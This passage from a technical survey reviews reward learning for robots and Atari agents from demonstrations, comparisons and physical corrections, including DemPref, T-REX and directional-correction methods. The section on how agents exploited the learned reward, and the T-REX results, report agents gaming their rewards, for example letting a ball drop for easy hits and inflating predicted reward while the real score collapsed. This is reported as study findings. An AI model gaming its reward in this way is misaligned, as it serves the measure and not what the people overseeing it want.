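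All these methods assume that a wearer's preferences stay the same during the session. *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Ten unimpaired people walked in an exoskeleton that imposed a personalised gait, a standard one or one taken at random from a database. The choice of gait had little effect on their experience compared with getting used to the device. The personalised gait was predicted from body measurements, walking speed and demographic data, not from stated preferences, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from tuning for comfort. But LineCoSpar's volunteers were also new to their exoskeleton, and a gait that felt bad in an early trial might have felt fine once they were used to the device.

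## Demonstrations first, then comparisons: the Fetch arm and Atari games

Someone teaching a robot arm can usually demonstrate the motion, if only clumsily, whereas an exoskeleton wearer can't demonstrate the walk she wants. Even a clumsy demonstration shows the robot roughly what the task is. A comparison is easier to get right but conveys at most one bit. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combined the two in DemPref, an algorithm that starts from demonstrations and then has the person compare attempts. Bıyık and colleagues later improved how it chooses questions and added a theorem about why the demonstrations should come first.

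Both teams tested it on Fetch, a wheeled robot with a seven-jointed arm. The robot has to move its gripper to a goal while keeping it low over the table and away from a block. The reward is a weighted sum of three features: the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height and its average distance from the block. The robot can measure these features but has to learn the weights ω.

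### Turning demonstrations and answers into a belief

DemPref keeps a belief b(ω), a probability distribution over all the weights the person might have. At first it treats every ω of length 1 or less as equally likely. The demonstrations then change the belief to

b⁰(ω) ∝ P(ω) × exp(β_D × ω · Σ Φ(ξ_D)), with the sum over all demonstrations

where P(ω) is the initial belief, Φ(ξ_D) lists the features of a demonstration and β_D is the reliability parameter of the Boltzmann model. After each comparison, the robot multiplies the belief by the probability of the person's answer:

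bⁱ⁺¹(ω) ∝ bⁱ(ω) × exp(ω · Φ(chosen)) / [exp(ω · Φ(chosen)) + exp(ω · Φ(rejected))]

In most of their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02, while the comparison formula has an implicit β of 1. The robot therefore treats people's comparisons as far more reliable than their demonstrations.

In the full Boltzmann model, the probability of a demonstration depends on how it compares with everything else the person could have done. DemPref's first formula leaves out the denominator that accounts for these alternatives, even though it varies with ω. In the cup example from the first section, one good demonstration raised the probability that both features matter from 33% to 47%. Without the denominator, it would have risen to 79%. Leaving out the denominator favours weights that give the demonstration a high score, even if they give the alternatives high scores too. The low β_D and the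 bound on the length of ω limit this error.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

Suppose a self-driving car is learning how fast its owner likes to merge, and initially treats every speed from 20 to 30 mph as equally likely. Asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph could split this range in half, but she can't answer because she can't feel the difference.

The first version of DemPref was prone to such questions because it chose them by volume removal, which tries to rule out as much of the belief as possible with each answer. For a question with options A and B, Bıyık and colleagues' version of this criterion amounts to maximising

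1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) is the probability that she picks A, averaged over the robot's belief. The score is highest when P(A) is one half. It doesn't matter whether the robot is unsure because it doesn't know her preferences or because she would be tossing a coin.

Information gain separates the two cases. It takes the robot's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights:

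information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | ω)

H is entropy, measured in bits. In the table, the robot's belief is split evenly between weights that favour A and weights that favour B.

| Question | Chance of picking A in each half of the belief | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't tell the options apart | 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| She can usually tell | 90% and 10% | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
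| One option is clearly better | 100% and 0% | 0.5 | 1 bit |

Showing the same trajectory twice is the worst possible question by information gain, but Bıyık and colleagues prove that it is among the best by the volume-removal criterion. In simulations on four tasks, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers. They also asked people to answer 15 questions of each kind in random order, on two simulated tasks (15 people) and on the real Fetch arm (12 people). People found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks and, on the two simulated tasks, preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

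Earlier work had found that choosing the question that would eliminate the most hypotheses works poorly when answers are noisy. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) simulated people choosing between lotteries and tried to work out which economic theory described each person. This method did worse than choosing questions at random, while choosing them by information gain did better.

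Easy questions also have a drawback. Bıyık and colleagues cite later research in which such questions could mislead people into thinking the robot hadn't learned something it had.

### When to stop asking

Because every question takes up someone's time, Bıyık and colleagues give each question Q a penalty c(Q), expressed in bits. The robot asks the question with the largest information gain minus penalty, and it stops asking when that difference is negative for every question.

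They prove that this rule is optimal by arguing that a question is worth no more later, on average, than it is now, so if no question is worth asking now, none will be later. This reasoning is valid for a list of questions fixed in advance, as long as each answer depends only on the question and the person's weights. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves diminishing returns under a similar independence condition and shows that returns need not diminish without it.

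But the proof no longer holds if the robot can choose each question after hearing the previous answer. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of one reward function and gives 5% to each of two others, and every question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits. The best first question is whether the favourite is right, but it yields only 0.47 bits on average, so the robot stops. If it asked anyway, there would be a 10% chance that the answer was no, and a follow-up question would then yield a full bit. On average, this plan yields 0.57 bits for a penalty of 0.55.

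That gain is trivial, but it grows with the number of possibilities that remain after a surprise. With 1,024 equally likely alternatives instead of two, the plan would yield 1.47 bits for a cost of 1. The rule can therefore stop too soon when the robot is confident and wrong, which can happen after a few misleading demonstrations. The rule worked well in the simulations, stopping close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

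### Do demonstrations have to come first?

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot gains at least as much information by asking questions after the demonstrations as by asking the same number before them. Their proof starts by splitting the total information into what the demonstrations provide and what the answers add. The demonstrations provide the same amount in either order, but what the answers add depends on which questions the robot asks, and a robot that has seen the demonstrations should be able to choose better ones.

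This certainly holds for a single question, because the robot picks the most informative question given what the demonstrations have taught it. With several questions, the proof requires the whole series to be at least as informative as any other series. DemPref doesn't guarantee this, because it chooses greedily, taking the best next question without planning ahead.

A small example shows that the theorem can fail. Suppose there are four trajectories and four equally likely reward functions, each of which scores a different trajectory one point above the rest. With β = 1, the person demonstrates her favourite trajectory 48% of the time and each of the others 17% of the time. The robot can ask two questions, which she answers without error. Each question can either split the reward functions two against two or single out one of them.

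If the robot asks first, its first question narrows the four possible reward functions to two, and its second narrows them to one. The robot has then gained 2 bits of information and knows her reward function exactly, so a demonstration can add nothing.

If she demonstrates first, the robot learns 0.17 bits and gives one reward function a probability of 48%. A question that separates that function from the other three is now closest to an even split. It is worth 1.00 bits, compared with 0.93 for a question that splits the functions two against two, so the greedy robot asks it. If the answer is no, three equally likely functions remain, and one more question can't always tell them apart. The second question adds 0.48 bits on average, which brings the total to 1.65 bits, less than the robot would have learned from the two questions alone.

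The theorem holds for a robot that plans all its questions together, since it could ask the same questions it would have asked without the demonstration. But finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, which is why DemPref chooses each question greedily. In the example, a third question would also close the gap.

The size of such losses is hard to bound. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that greedy information gain has no performance guarantee when the robot sees each answer before choosing the next question, and *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) makes the same point. Golovin and colleagues constructed cases in which greedy information gain needs vastly more questions than the best plan, because some questions are useful only in combination. In these cases, the learner only has to find out which group contains the true hypothesis. A robot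 often faces a similar task, because many different weights lead to the same best behaviour.

More recent systems that use language models to question people still choose questions greedily. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) proves that its greedy questions lose at most about 37% of the achievable information if returns diminish. *Whom to Query for What* (2026), whose method chooses both the question and the people to ask, also assumes diminishing returns. Even if that assumption holds, it isn't enough to establish the theorem about order. The greedy robot in the example above got 81% of the information still available after the demonstration, well within the guarantee, and still ended up behind.

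In practice the order seems to matter little. Bıyık and colleagues compared both orders in 100 simulated runs on each of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 questions. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but only slightly. They used a single demonstration because more would have made the difference very small. Leaving out the demonstration did much more harm, especially when the robot had asked only a few questions.

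### What one demonstration is worth in simulation

Palan and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched the true weights in direction. The tasks were driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching with the Fetch arm. A planning program given the true reward function produced the demonstrations.

With one demonstration, the robot needed 10 questions to reach an accuracy that otherwise took 30 questions for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for Fetch. The figures of 30 and 35 are less certain than they look, because the paper describes runs of only 25 questions, each repeated eight times.

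More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one for landing, but for driving they helped only during the first 10 questions. On the Fetch task, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce on this task, even for a planning program, and the poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights, as happened with the ten tilted cups in the first section.

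Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as one of the options in each question. The person ranks it against two new attempts, and her favourite replaces it in the next question. This is close to APRIL's comparison with the best attempt so far, except that the first attempt comes from a person. The method helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task with a poor demonstration, 10 of these questions worked better than 25 ordinary ones. With a good demonstration, 10 did about as well as 20 ordinary ones.

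Asking for a full ranking is also more efficient than asking for a favourite. The robot learned as much from rankings of three attempts as from choices of the best of five. This is plausible because three attempts can be ranked in six ways, so a ranking can give up to 2.6 bits of information, while a choice among five gives at most 2.3.

### Fifteen people teach the Fetch arm

In Palan and colleagues' user study, 15 people steered the real robot arm with a keyboard and taught it in two ways. In one condition, they gave five demonstrations, and the robot learned from these by inverse reinforcement learning. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal. The robot then trained in simulation on each learned reward function and performed the task in a slightly different scene.

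People judged that the robot taught with DemPref did the task better, and said they would rather use DemPref in future (p = 0.0201 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm. The robot that learned only from demonstrations sometimes didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases it had put too much weight on avoiding the block, and when the block was closer than in training, avoiding it seemed to outweigh reaching the goal.

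The researchers chose the numbers of demonstrations and questions so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with both methods. The difference in the study therefore probably arose because real people teach less well than simulated ones, and above all because they give poor demonstrations. No group gave only comparisons, so the study shows the benefit of replacing four demonstrations with 15 questions, but not what the one remaining demonstration contributed.

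People did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, so they spent about 11 minutes waiting, and several complained. One also found it hard to understand the purpose of the questions. Bıyık and colleagues later cut the computation by choosing from 500,000 questions prepared in advance.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

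A robot with three hand-made features has very little to learn. A year before DemPref, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations and comparisons without such features. Its agents played nine Atari games from the pixels on the screen, with the score blacked out.

An agent first learned to imitate a few games played by an expert. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips from the agent's play, and a neural network learned a reward function that predicted these choices under the Boltzmann model. The agent trained on the predicted reward and produced new clips for the annotator to compare, and these steps repeated. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. In most experiments, the annotator was a program with access to the real score.

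The table gives average scores with the full schedule. For the column with both kinds of feedback, the reward network also trained on pairs in which the expert's clip was automatically labeled as better than the agent's.

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
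| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations made the biggest difference in games that require a lot of exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders and avoid enemies for a long time before scoring. An agent that acts at random never gets that far, so the annotator can only compare equally useless clips. A demonstration shows the agent where to go. In Q*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone.

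As with DemPref, a few demonstrations helped a lot. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them. Poor demonstrations hurt performance here too. The expert was not very good at Enduro, a racing game, and agents scored higher without the demonstrations.

Adding comparisons to demonstrations worked better than pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where the comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the automatic labels were included. But the agents usually performed far worse than the expert, and on average surpassed the expert only in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. One reason is that comparisons don't show how much better one behavior is than another. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, partly because the comparisons didn't show how valuable it is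 to bring rescued divers to the surface.

Choosing questions carefully, which is central to DemPref, didn't help in Atari. Ibarz and colleagues picked clips at random because selecting those on which several reward networks disagreed hadn't improved results and had slowed training.

### How agents exploited the learned reward

Human annotators did about as well as the program in most games, but better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They made mistakes on 5 to 10% of comparisons, which mattered mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. A bigger problem was that they rewarded behaviour they thought would lead to success. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which costs no points, and the agent became passive.

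Agents also exploited errors in reward functions learned from the program's answers. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward network from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that the network wrongly rated highly, and there was no further feedback to correct the error.

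When comparisons continued during training, such failures were temporary. Once the agent exploited an error often, clips of it came up for comparison, the annotator rejected them, and the network learned to give them a lower reward. This is a practical reason to spread comparisons over the whole of training. The correction depends on the annotator recognising the bad behaviour, which is easy for a program that has access to the game score.

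### Ranking poor demonstrations: T-REX

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) collected all the human input before training. Their method, T-REX, starts with several poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best and tries to infer what makes some better than others. If someone ranks three attempts at carrying a cup, with the cup tilted by 40, 30 and 20 degrees, the robot can infer that a level cup would probably be better still, even though no one has demonstrated one. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would instead treat the tilt as correct and try to explain it.

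T-REX trains a neural network r̂ that gives a reward to each state s, by minimising

L = −Σ log [exp(Σ r̂(s) in the better attempt) / (exp(Σ r̂(s) in the better attempt) + exp(Σ r̂(s) in the worse attempt))]

where the outer sum runs over ranked pairs. This is the Boltzmann model again, now applied to demonstrations. Unlike a single demonstration, a ranking rules out a reward of zero for everything.

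Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on images. For most games, Brown and colleagues therefore took thousands of pairs of short clips from the demonstrations and assumed that the clip from the better demonstration was the better clip. This is often false, since a good game can contain a bad moment, but the errors tend to average out. They also chose clips so that the one from the better demonstration started at the same point in the game as the other clip or later, which makes the network more likely to give higher rewards as the game progresses.

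The Atari demonstrations came from partly trained agents. The table compares the best demonstration with T-REX trained on two different rankings, one based on the real score and one made by crowd workers who watched pairs of videos. Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, so it overstates how well the method typically performs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | Accuracy of people's rankings | T-REX, ranked by people |
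|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX surpassed the best demonstration in seven of eight games with correct rankings and in five with people's rankings. This is strong evidence that a learner can outperform its demonstrators, but a high score doesn't prove that it has learned what they wanted. On Q*bert, the learned reward function predicted the scores of new attempts poorly. The agent did well because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained. In Pong, the network had learned to rate long games above winning ones.

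Demonstrations by novice players also gave mixed results. When ranked by score, they produced agents that far outscored the best human game in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent scored nothing, and in Ms Pacman it scored less than half as much as the best novice. Both games involve mazes and competing goals, as does Hero. Demonstrations that never get far into such a game can't show what matters later in it.

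Brown and colleagues point out that T-REX needs 66 comparisons, while the results they compare it with, from Ibarz and colleagues' method, used 3,400. T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest despite much worse demonstrations, and lower in the other four games that both teams tested. The difference in human effort is smaller than it looks, because each of the 66 comparisons covers whole games instead of 1.7-second clips, and crowd workers gave six answers for each pair, nearly 400 in all. T-REX's human input also ends before training begins, so nobody is there to notice when the agent exploits the reward function.

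In simulated running tasks, T-REX worked about as well on most sets of demonstrations when they were ranked by the order in which a learning agent had produced them, on the assumption that later attempts were better. In 2020, Brown, Goo and Niekum went further and generated the ranking automatically. They trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations, added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions and assumed that more noise meant worse behaviour.

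All these agents have since been surpassed at Atari. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set, though it learned from the real score. The method of training on demonstrations and then on comparisons has lasted much longer. OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, first on answers written by people and then on people's rankings of the model's own answers.

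## Learning goals from demonstrations, pushes and comparisons together

DemPref collects demonstrations before the robot acts and comparisons afterward. A person next to a robot arm can also give feedback while it is moving, by pushing it. Many controllers treat a push as a disturbance: the arm gives way for safety, then returns to its planned path. A person who wants her cup carried lower has to hold the arm down until the task is over. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued that such a push is deliberate and therefore evidence about what the person wants, since she wouldn't have needed to intervene if the robot had been pursuing the right goal.

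### From a push to new reward weights

A push lasts only a moment, but the reward function scores a whole trajectory. The robot therefore estimates the trajectory that the person has in mind by bending its own plan in the direction of the push:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U

Here ξ_R is the planned trajectory, U records the force of the push and when it came, μ sets how far the plan bends, and A⁻¹ spreads the change smoothly along the trajectory. The robot then compares the features of the two trajectories and changes its weights:

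new ω = ω + α × [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

This is the preference perceptron's update with a step size α, although Bajcsy and her co-workers derived it from a Boltzmann model of how people push. Their robot replans at once and finishes the current task in the new way, whereas Baxter used feedback to do better on its next attempt.

Ten people tried the method on a seven-jointed JACO2 arm carrying a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop, and people had to push the arm to correct it. Each person did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that returned to its plan after every push. With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the motion was closer to the intended one (p < 0.0001 for all three). They rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on average on a seven-point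 scale, against 1.7 for the other robot, but did not find it more predictable.

The test made pushes easy to interpret because the robot considered only two features, its speed and whichever feature was wrong in that task.

### When one push changes several features

Suppose the robot gives a weight of 2 to each of two features, how low the cup is and how far it is from a laptop. The person pushes the arm down because the cup is too high. The laptop is under the path, so the push also moves the cup closer to it. If the first feature rises by 1, the second falls by 1 and α is 1, the weights become 3 and 1. The robot has correctly learned to carry the cup lower, but it has also learned to give less weight to the distance from the laptop, which the person never intended. Losey and colleagues observed this problem when people corrected one thing and disturbed another.

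Ngui and colleagues describe a remedy that Bajcsy and her co-workers tested in 2018, in which the robot updates only the feature that changed most. This reduced unintended learning, but it relies on the intended change being the largest, and in this example the two changes are equal. Bobu and colleagues later had the robot learn less from any correction that its known features explain poorly. That helps when the person is correcting something the robot doesn't measure, but here the known features explain the push well in two different ways.

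Single pushes can also mislead because people often need several to fix one fault. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that a robot loses information if it learns from each push separately. For example, someone steering a cup around a vase might push the robot's arm left and then back right. The two pushes may cancel out if the robot learns from them separately, even though together they show that the person wants the cup to go around the vase.

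### Using only the direction of a correction

A push can also be too large to improve the motion, and people have to be more precise as the robot gets better. Suppose the best height for the cup is 30 cm, and being too low is as bad as being too high. When the cup is at 50 cm, any downward push of less than 40 cm improves the motion. When it is at 32 cm, the push has to be smaller than 4 cm.

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, remove this requirement by ignoring the size of the correction. Let u be the robot's motor commands, a the person's change to them and ω* her true weights. The correction only has to point in a direction in which her reward begins to rise:

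∇R(u; ω*) · a > 0

Half of all possible directions meet this condition as long as the reward has a nonzero slope at the current motion, however close that motion is to the best one.

Each correction then rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose the reward is ω · Φ plus a fixed term for reaching the goal. If a small change in direction a alters the features at rates d and the fixed term at rate c, the condition becomes

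ω* · d + c > 0

This is a half-space, so the weights on one side of a flat boundary remain possible and the robot discards the rest. The boundary always passes through the robot's current guess. Since the robot has chosen the best motion for that guess, a tiny change to the motion in any direction leaves the reward under that guess unchanged, so ω · d + c = 0 at the guess.

Suppose there are only two weights, one for a low cup and one for distance from the laptop. Each lies between 0 and 4, so the possible pairs form a square. The robot first guesses the centre, (2, 2). The downward push raises one feature as fast as it lowers the other, so the boundary is the square's diagonal, and the robot keeps the triangle in which the low cup has the larger weight. Its next guess is the centre of the largest ellipse that fits inside the triangle, which is about (2.67, 1.33). If she cares about both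 features equally or almost equally, this guess again gives the laptop too little weight, but the triangle still contains weights such as (4, 3.5), so later corrections can fix the error. If she next pushes the arm away from the laptop, the new boundary runs through the guess, parallel to the diagonal, and the robot keeps the strip between the two lines.

Jin and colleagues' convergence result states that, with r weights, each correction leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the remaining volume. The volume therefore shrinks exponentially, and the robot reaches a chosen tolerance ε after at most

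r × ln(B/ε) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, where B is the largest weight allowed. For a simulated pendulum with four weights of up to 5 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 55 corrections.

The result assumes that the true weights lie in the initial region, that all the relevant features and the robot's dynamics are known, and that the robot finds a locally best motion for each guess of the weights. Each correction must also point towards an improvement, although if the person corrects the same motion several times, only the average of those corrections must. One wrong correction can permanently remove the true weights from the region, whereas a perceptron could recover from it.

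The stated fraction is wrong for two weights. It allows at most half of the triangle to remain after the second push, but the strip contains five ninths of it. The volume still shrinks exponentially, because half of the ellipse always lies on the side that the robot discards. More seriously, a small volume doesn't mean the robot knows the weights. If every push trades height against distance from the laptop, the strip gets narrower but no shorter, and it can still contain both (1.5, 1) and (3.5, 3). The robot will carry the cup correctly in this scene, where only the difference between the weights matters, but it may carry it incorrectly when the laptop is somewhere else.

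In the user study, 17 volunteers used a keyboard to teach a simulated arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate. They did five rounds of each task with each method, without knowing which method they were using. In the method that used the perceptron update, holding a key for longer made a larger correction.

| Game | What the robot used | Successful rounds | Corrections per successful round |
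|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Direction only | 98% | 3.7 |
| Robot arm | Direction and size | 80% | 11.2 |
| Quadrotor | Direction only | 94% | 3.3 |
| Quadrotor | Direction and size | 82% | 12.2 |

The differences are large, but they may not all come from ignoring the size of corrections. The perceptron update takes a step of fixed scale from its last guess, while the directional method moves to the middle of the weights that are still possible. Key presses also convey size poorly, whereas someone holding a real robot arm can feel how far she is moving it. People needed few corrections partly because a round counted as a success once the robot got through, which usually happened long before its weights were accurate. After practising on the game, a novice taught a real quadrotor to fly through a gate with three corrections.

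### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

More pushes of the same kind can't shorten the strip in the example, but moving the laptop can, as in Ngui and colleagues' scene edits. The cup's height stays the same, so height can't explain the improvement.

The FERRET method learns from traces, which are sequences of states that run from bad to acceptable. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls steadily along each trace. The most consistent version describes every object by its position relative to the gripper, so moving the laptop 10 cm to the left has the same effect as moving the gripper 10 cm to the right, and the method can learn from both kinds of correction. This also explains why it succeeded when a cup stood beside the laptop. Moving the gripper away increases its distance from both objects, while moving the laptop changes only the distance between the gripper and the laptop.

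Two other versions used graph networks, which learn the relations between objects on their own. They tended to mark too wide an area around the laptop as bad. They did better when the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. When their training included closed-cup traces labelled as showing no preference, they made almost no errors for the closed cup. These are early results, with five training runs per setting. Scene edits also hold the motion fixed, so they can't teach how fast the arm should move or how it should bend.

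### One method for three kinds of feedback

Mehta and Losey do without a list of features altogether. In their unified method, neural networks assign a reward directly to each state, and the person can give demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. The idea is to treat what she provides as better than some alternative, and to have the robot generate most of the alternatives:

1. The robot takes each demonstration or correction ξ and adds smooth random bends to it. Each alternative is ξ + Mλ, where λ is random noise and M smooths it.
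2. It turns the feedback into pairs. A demonstration beats its alternatives. The corrected part of a motion beats both the robot's original version of that part and the alternatives to the correction. In a comparison, the chosen attempt beats only the rejected one.
3. It trains three reward networks on all the pairs, using the same Boltzmann loss as T-REX.
4. It plans the motion with the highest average reward, and the person can then give more feedback.

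The generated alternatives turn a few inputs into enough pairs to train a network. The three networks start from different random settings, so they tend to disagree where the feedback gives little information. The robot can use this disagreement to choose comparisons by information gain, as DemPref does. In the last step, it uses a standard trajectory optimiser instead of reinforcement learning, which would require long trial and error next to a person.

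Mehta and Losey first tested the method with 15 simulated teachers, who taught a Franka arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Each learner received six inputs, and the researchers measured the regret of its final trajectory. Two demonstrations, two pushes and two comparisons led to lower regret than six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. The full method also beat three other learners that had no features: behaviour cloning, an adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning, and Ibarz and colleagues' Atari method. Its regret did not differ significantly from that of a Bayesian learner, based on Jeon and colleagues' work, that knew all the relevant features.

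Corrections by themselves worked better than corrections combined with comparisons, so variety alone doesn't explain this result. According to Mehta and Losey, corrections work well because the robot learns after each one. The next correction can then address whatever is still wrong, while people give all the demonstrations before the robot has learned anything.

In the study with 15 people described earlier, each person taught one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. The unified method had significantly lower regret than the adversarial and Atari methods on all three tasks, but significantly lower regret than behaviour cloning only on keeping away from the person. People thought it had learned better than the other three methods. They would also rather use it again than the adversarial or Atari methods, though waiting time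 may have influenced this preference. Teaching took about 10 minutes with the unified method or behaviour cloning, and more than 15 with the other two.

This is good evidence that the method works with very little feedback, but weaker evidence that mixing kinds of feedback helps. The four methods also differed in how they learned, and some were tested in conditions far from those they were designed for. The Atari method, for example, received four comparisons instead of thousands.

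Learning without given features also has a drawback. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 teachers who each gave one demonstration and ten comparisons. DemPref did better than the unified method when it was given all three relevant features. When one was missing, DemPref got worse as the comparisons accumulated, because it fitted them using only the other two features, and the unified method overtook it.

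### Changing the list of features with words

A robot can also keep its list of features and let people add missing ones. In FERL, which FERRET builds on, people provide traces that show a missing feature. In Mehta and Losey's simulations, FERL used ten traces for each missing feature, in addition to the 20 ordinary inputs, and still did worse than the unified method.

Naming the feature is much less work. In FLEX, the method from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a person might tell the robot not to spill coffee on her laptop. A language model can then edit the robot's list of features by adding distance from the laptop, generalising this to distance from all electronic devices, and removing an irrelevant feature such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations. This division is sensible because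 people can easily name what matters but would struggle to put a number on how much it matters.

The researchers tested FLEX in seven navigation scenarios that required different combinations of these changes. It scored at least 0.91 in every scenario, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. In their worst scenarios, a method that could only add features scored 0.59 and one that could only remove them scored 0.43. Asking the language model for a new list in a single step worked well in some scenarios but scored only 0.64 when the list needed one more feature.

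Twelve people then gave typed corrections to a simulated Franka arm, five in a row with each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than the add-only and remove-only methods (p = 0.006 and p = 0.031), but not significantly easier to use. A language model could guess the preferences in the study, such as keeping a lit candle away from paper. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX would have more trouble with personal or unusual preferences. FLEX also doesn't use the wording of a correction to set feature weights. If distance from the laptop is already on the list, asking the robot to stay even further away doesn't by itself make that feature count for more.

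### When a nearby alternative is better

The unified method assumes that a correction is better than both the robot's original motion and the alternatives the robot generates. Suppose the robot tilts the cup by 30 degrees, and the person straightens it to 15 degrees although she wants it level. The robot correctly learns that 15 degrees is better than 30. But it also generates alternatives at, say, 10 and 20 degrees and learns that 15 is better than both, even though 10 is closer to level.

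Such false pairs can be common. In Jin and colleagues' geometry, half of all directions lead uphill wherever the reward still has a slope, so about half of small random changes to an unfinished correction would improve it. Training on these pairs teaches the networks that 15 degrees is the best tilt. If she later straightens the cup to 5 degrees, the robot learns that 5 is better than 15, but the false pairs from the first correction stay in its data. Jain and colleagues' maximum margin planner had a similar problem because it treated every small improvement as the best trajectory.

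The robot could avoid these errors by comparing each correction only with the motion it replaced, but it would then have very few pairs to train a network. The simulations were unlikely to expose the problem because the simulated teachers chose their inputs to maximise the true reward. Real people who stop a correction halfway, expecting to correct the robot again, are a harder test of the method.

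Demonstrations can fail in the same way. Mehta and Losey give the example of a teacher who can't reach across the table, so all her demonstrations stop short of the goal. Alternatives that go a little further would be better, but the robot learns to reject them, and more demonstrations only strengthen the error. Mehta and Losey suggest that comparisons could reveal this bias, because the teacher can still recognise an attempt that reaches the other side. Their method already treats comparisons more cautiously, generating no alternatives to the winner, but it cannot yet determine which kind of feedback is reliable.

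The assumption can also lead the robot to learn preferences the person doesn't have. Someone who doesn't care about the angle of the robot's wrist still has to demonstrate the task with the wrist at some angle. The robot learns that this angle is better than nearby ones, which does no harm until it conflicts with something she does care about.

### What the moment of a correction reveals

Sometimes the robot's original motion is as good as the corrected one. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* cites an earlier finding by the same team that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. A robot therefore has reason to consider why someone intervened when she did, as well as where she moved its arm.

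The team studied this with 3,585 corrections from the Kinova trials described earlier, in which the arm put blocks into coloured holes. They trained a neural network to predict when someone would intervene, given the robot's motion and a possible goal. With all goals equally likely at first, Bayes' rule turns this prediction into evidence about the goal:

P(goal | time of correction) ∝ P(time of correction | goal)

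If the arm is moving towards the blue hole, an early correction is evidence that the person wants the block in the red hole. Someone with that goal may intervene as soon as the arm turns the wrong way, while someone who wants the block in the blue hole but sees that the arm is slightly off target may wait until the end.

For corrections that began within the first 90% of the motion, the researchers estimated the goal best by combining the correction's timing with where the person took hold of the gripper and how she first moved it. When they included later corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position and movement alone. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the goal. Timing is therefore most useful to a robot that must respond while the person is still moving it, though the researchers have tested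 this only on recorded data.

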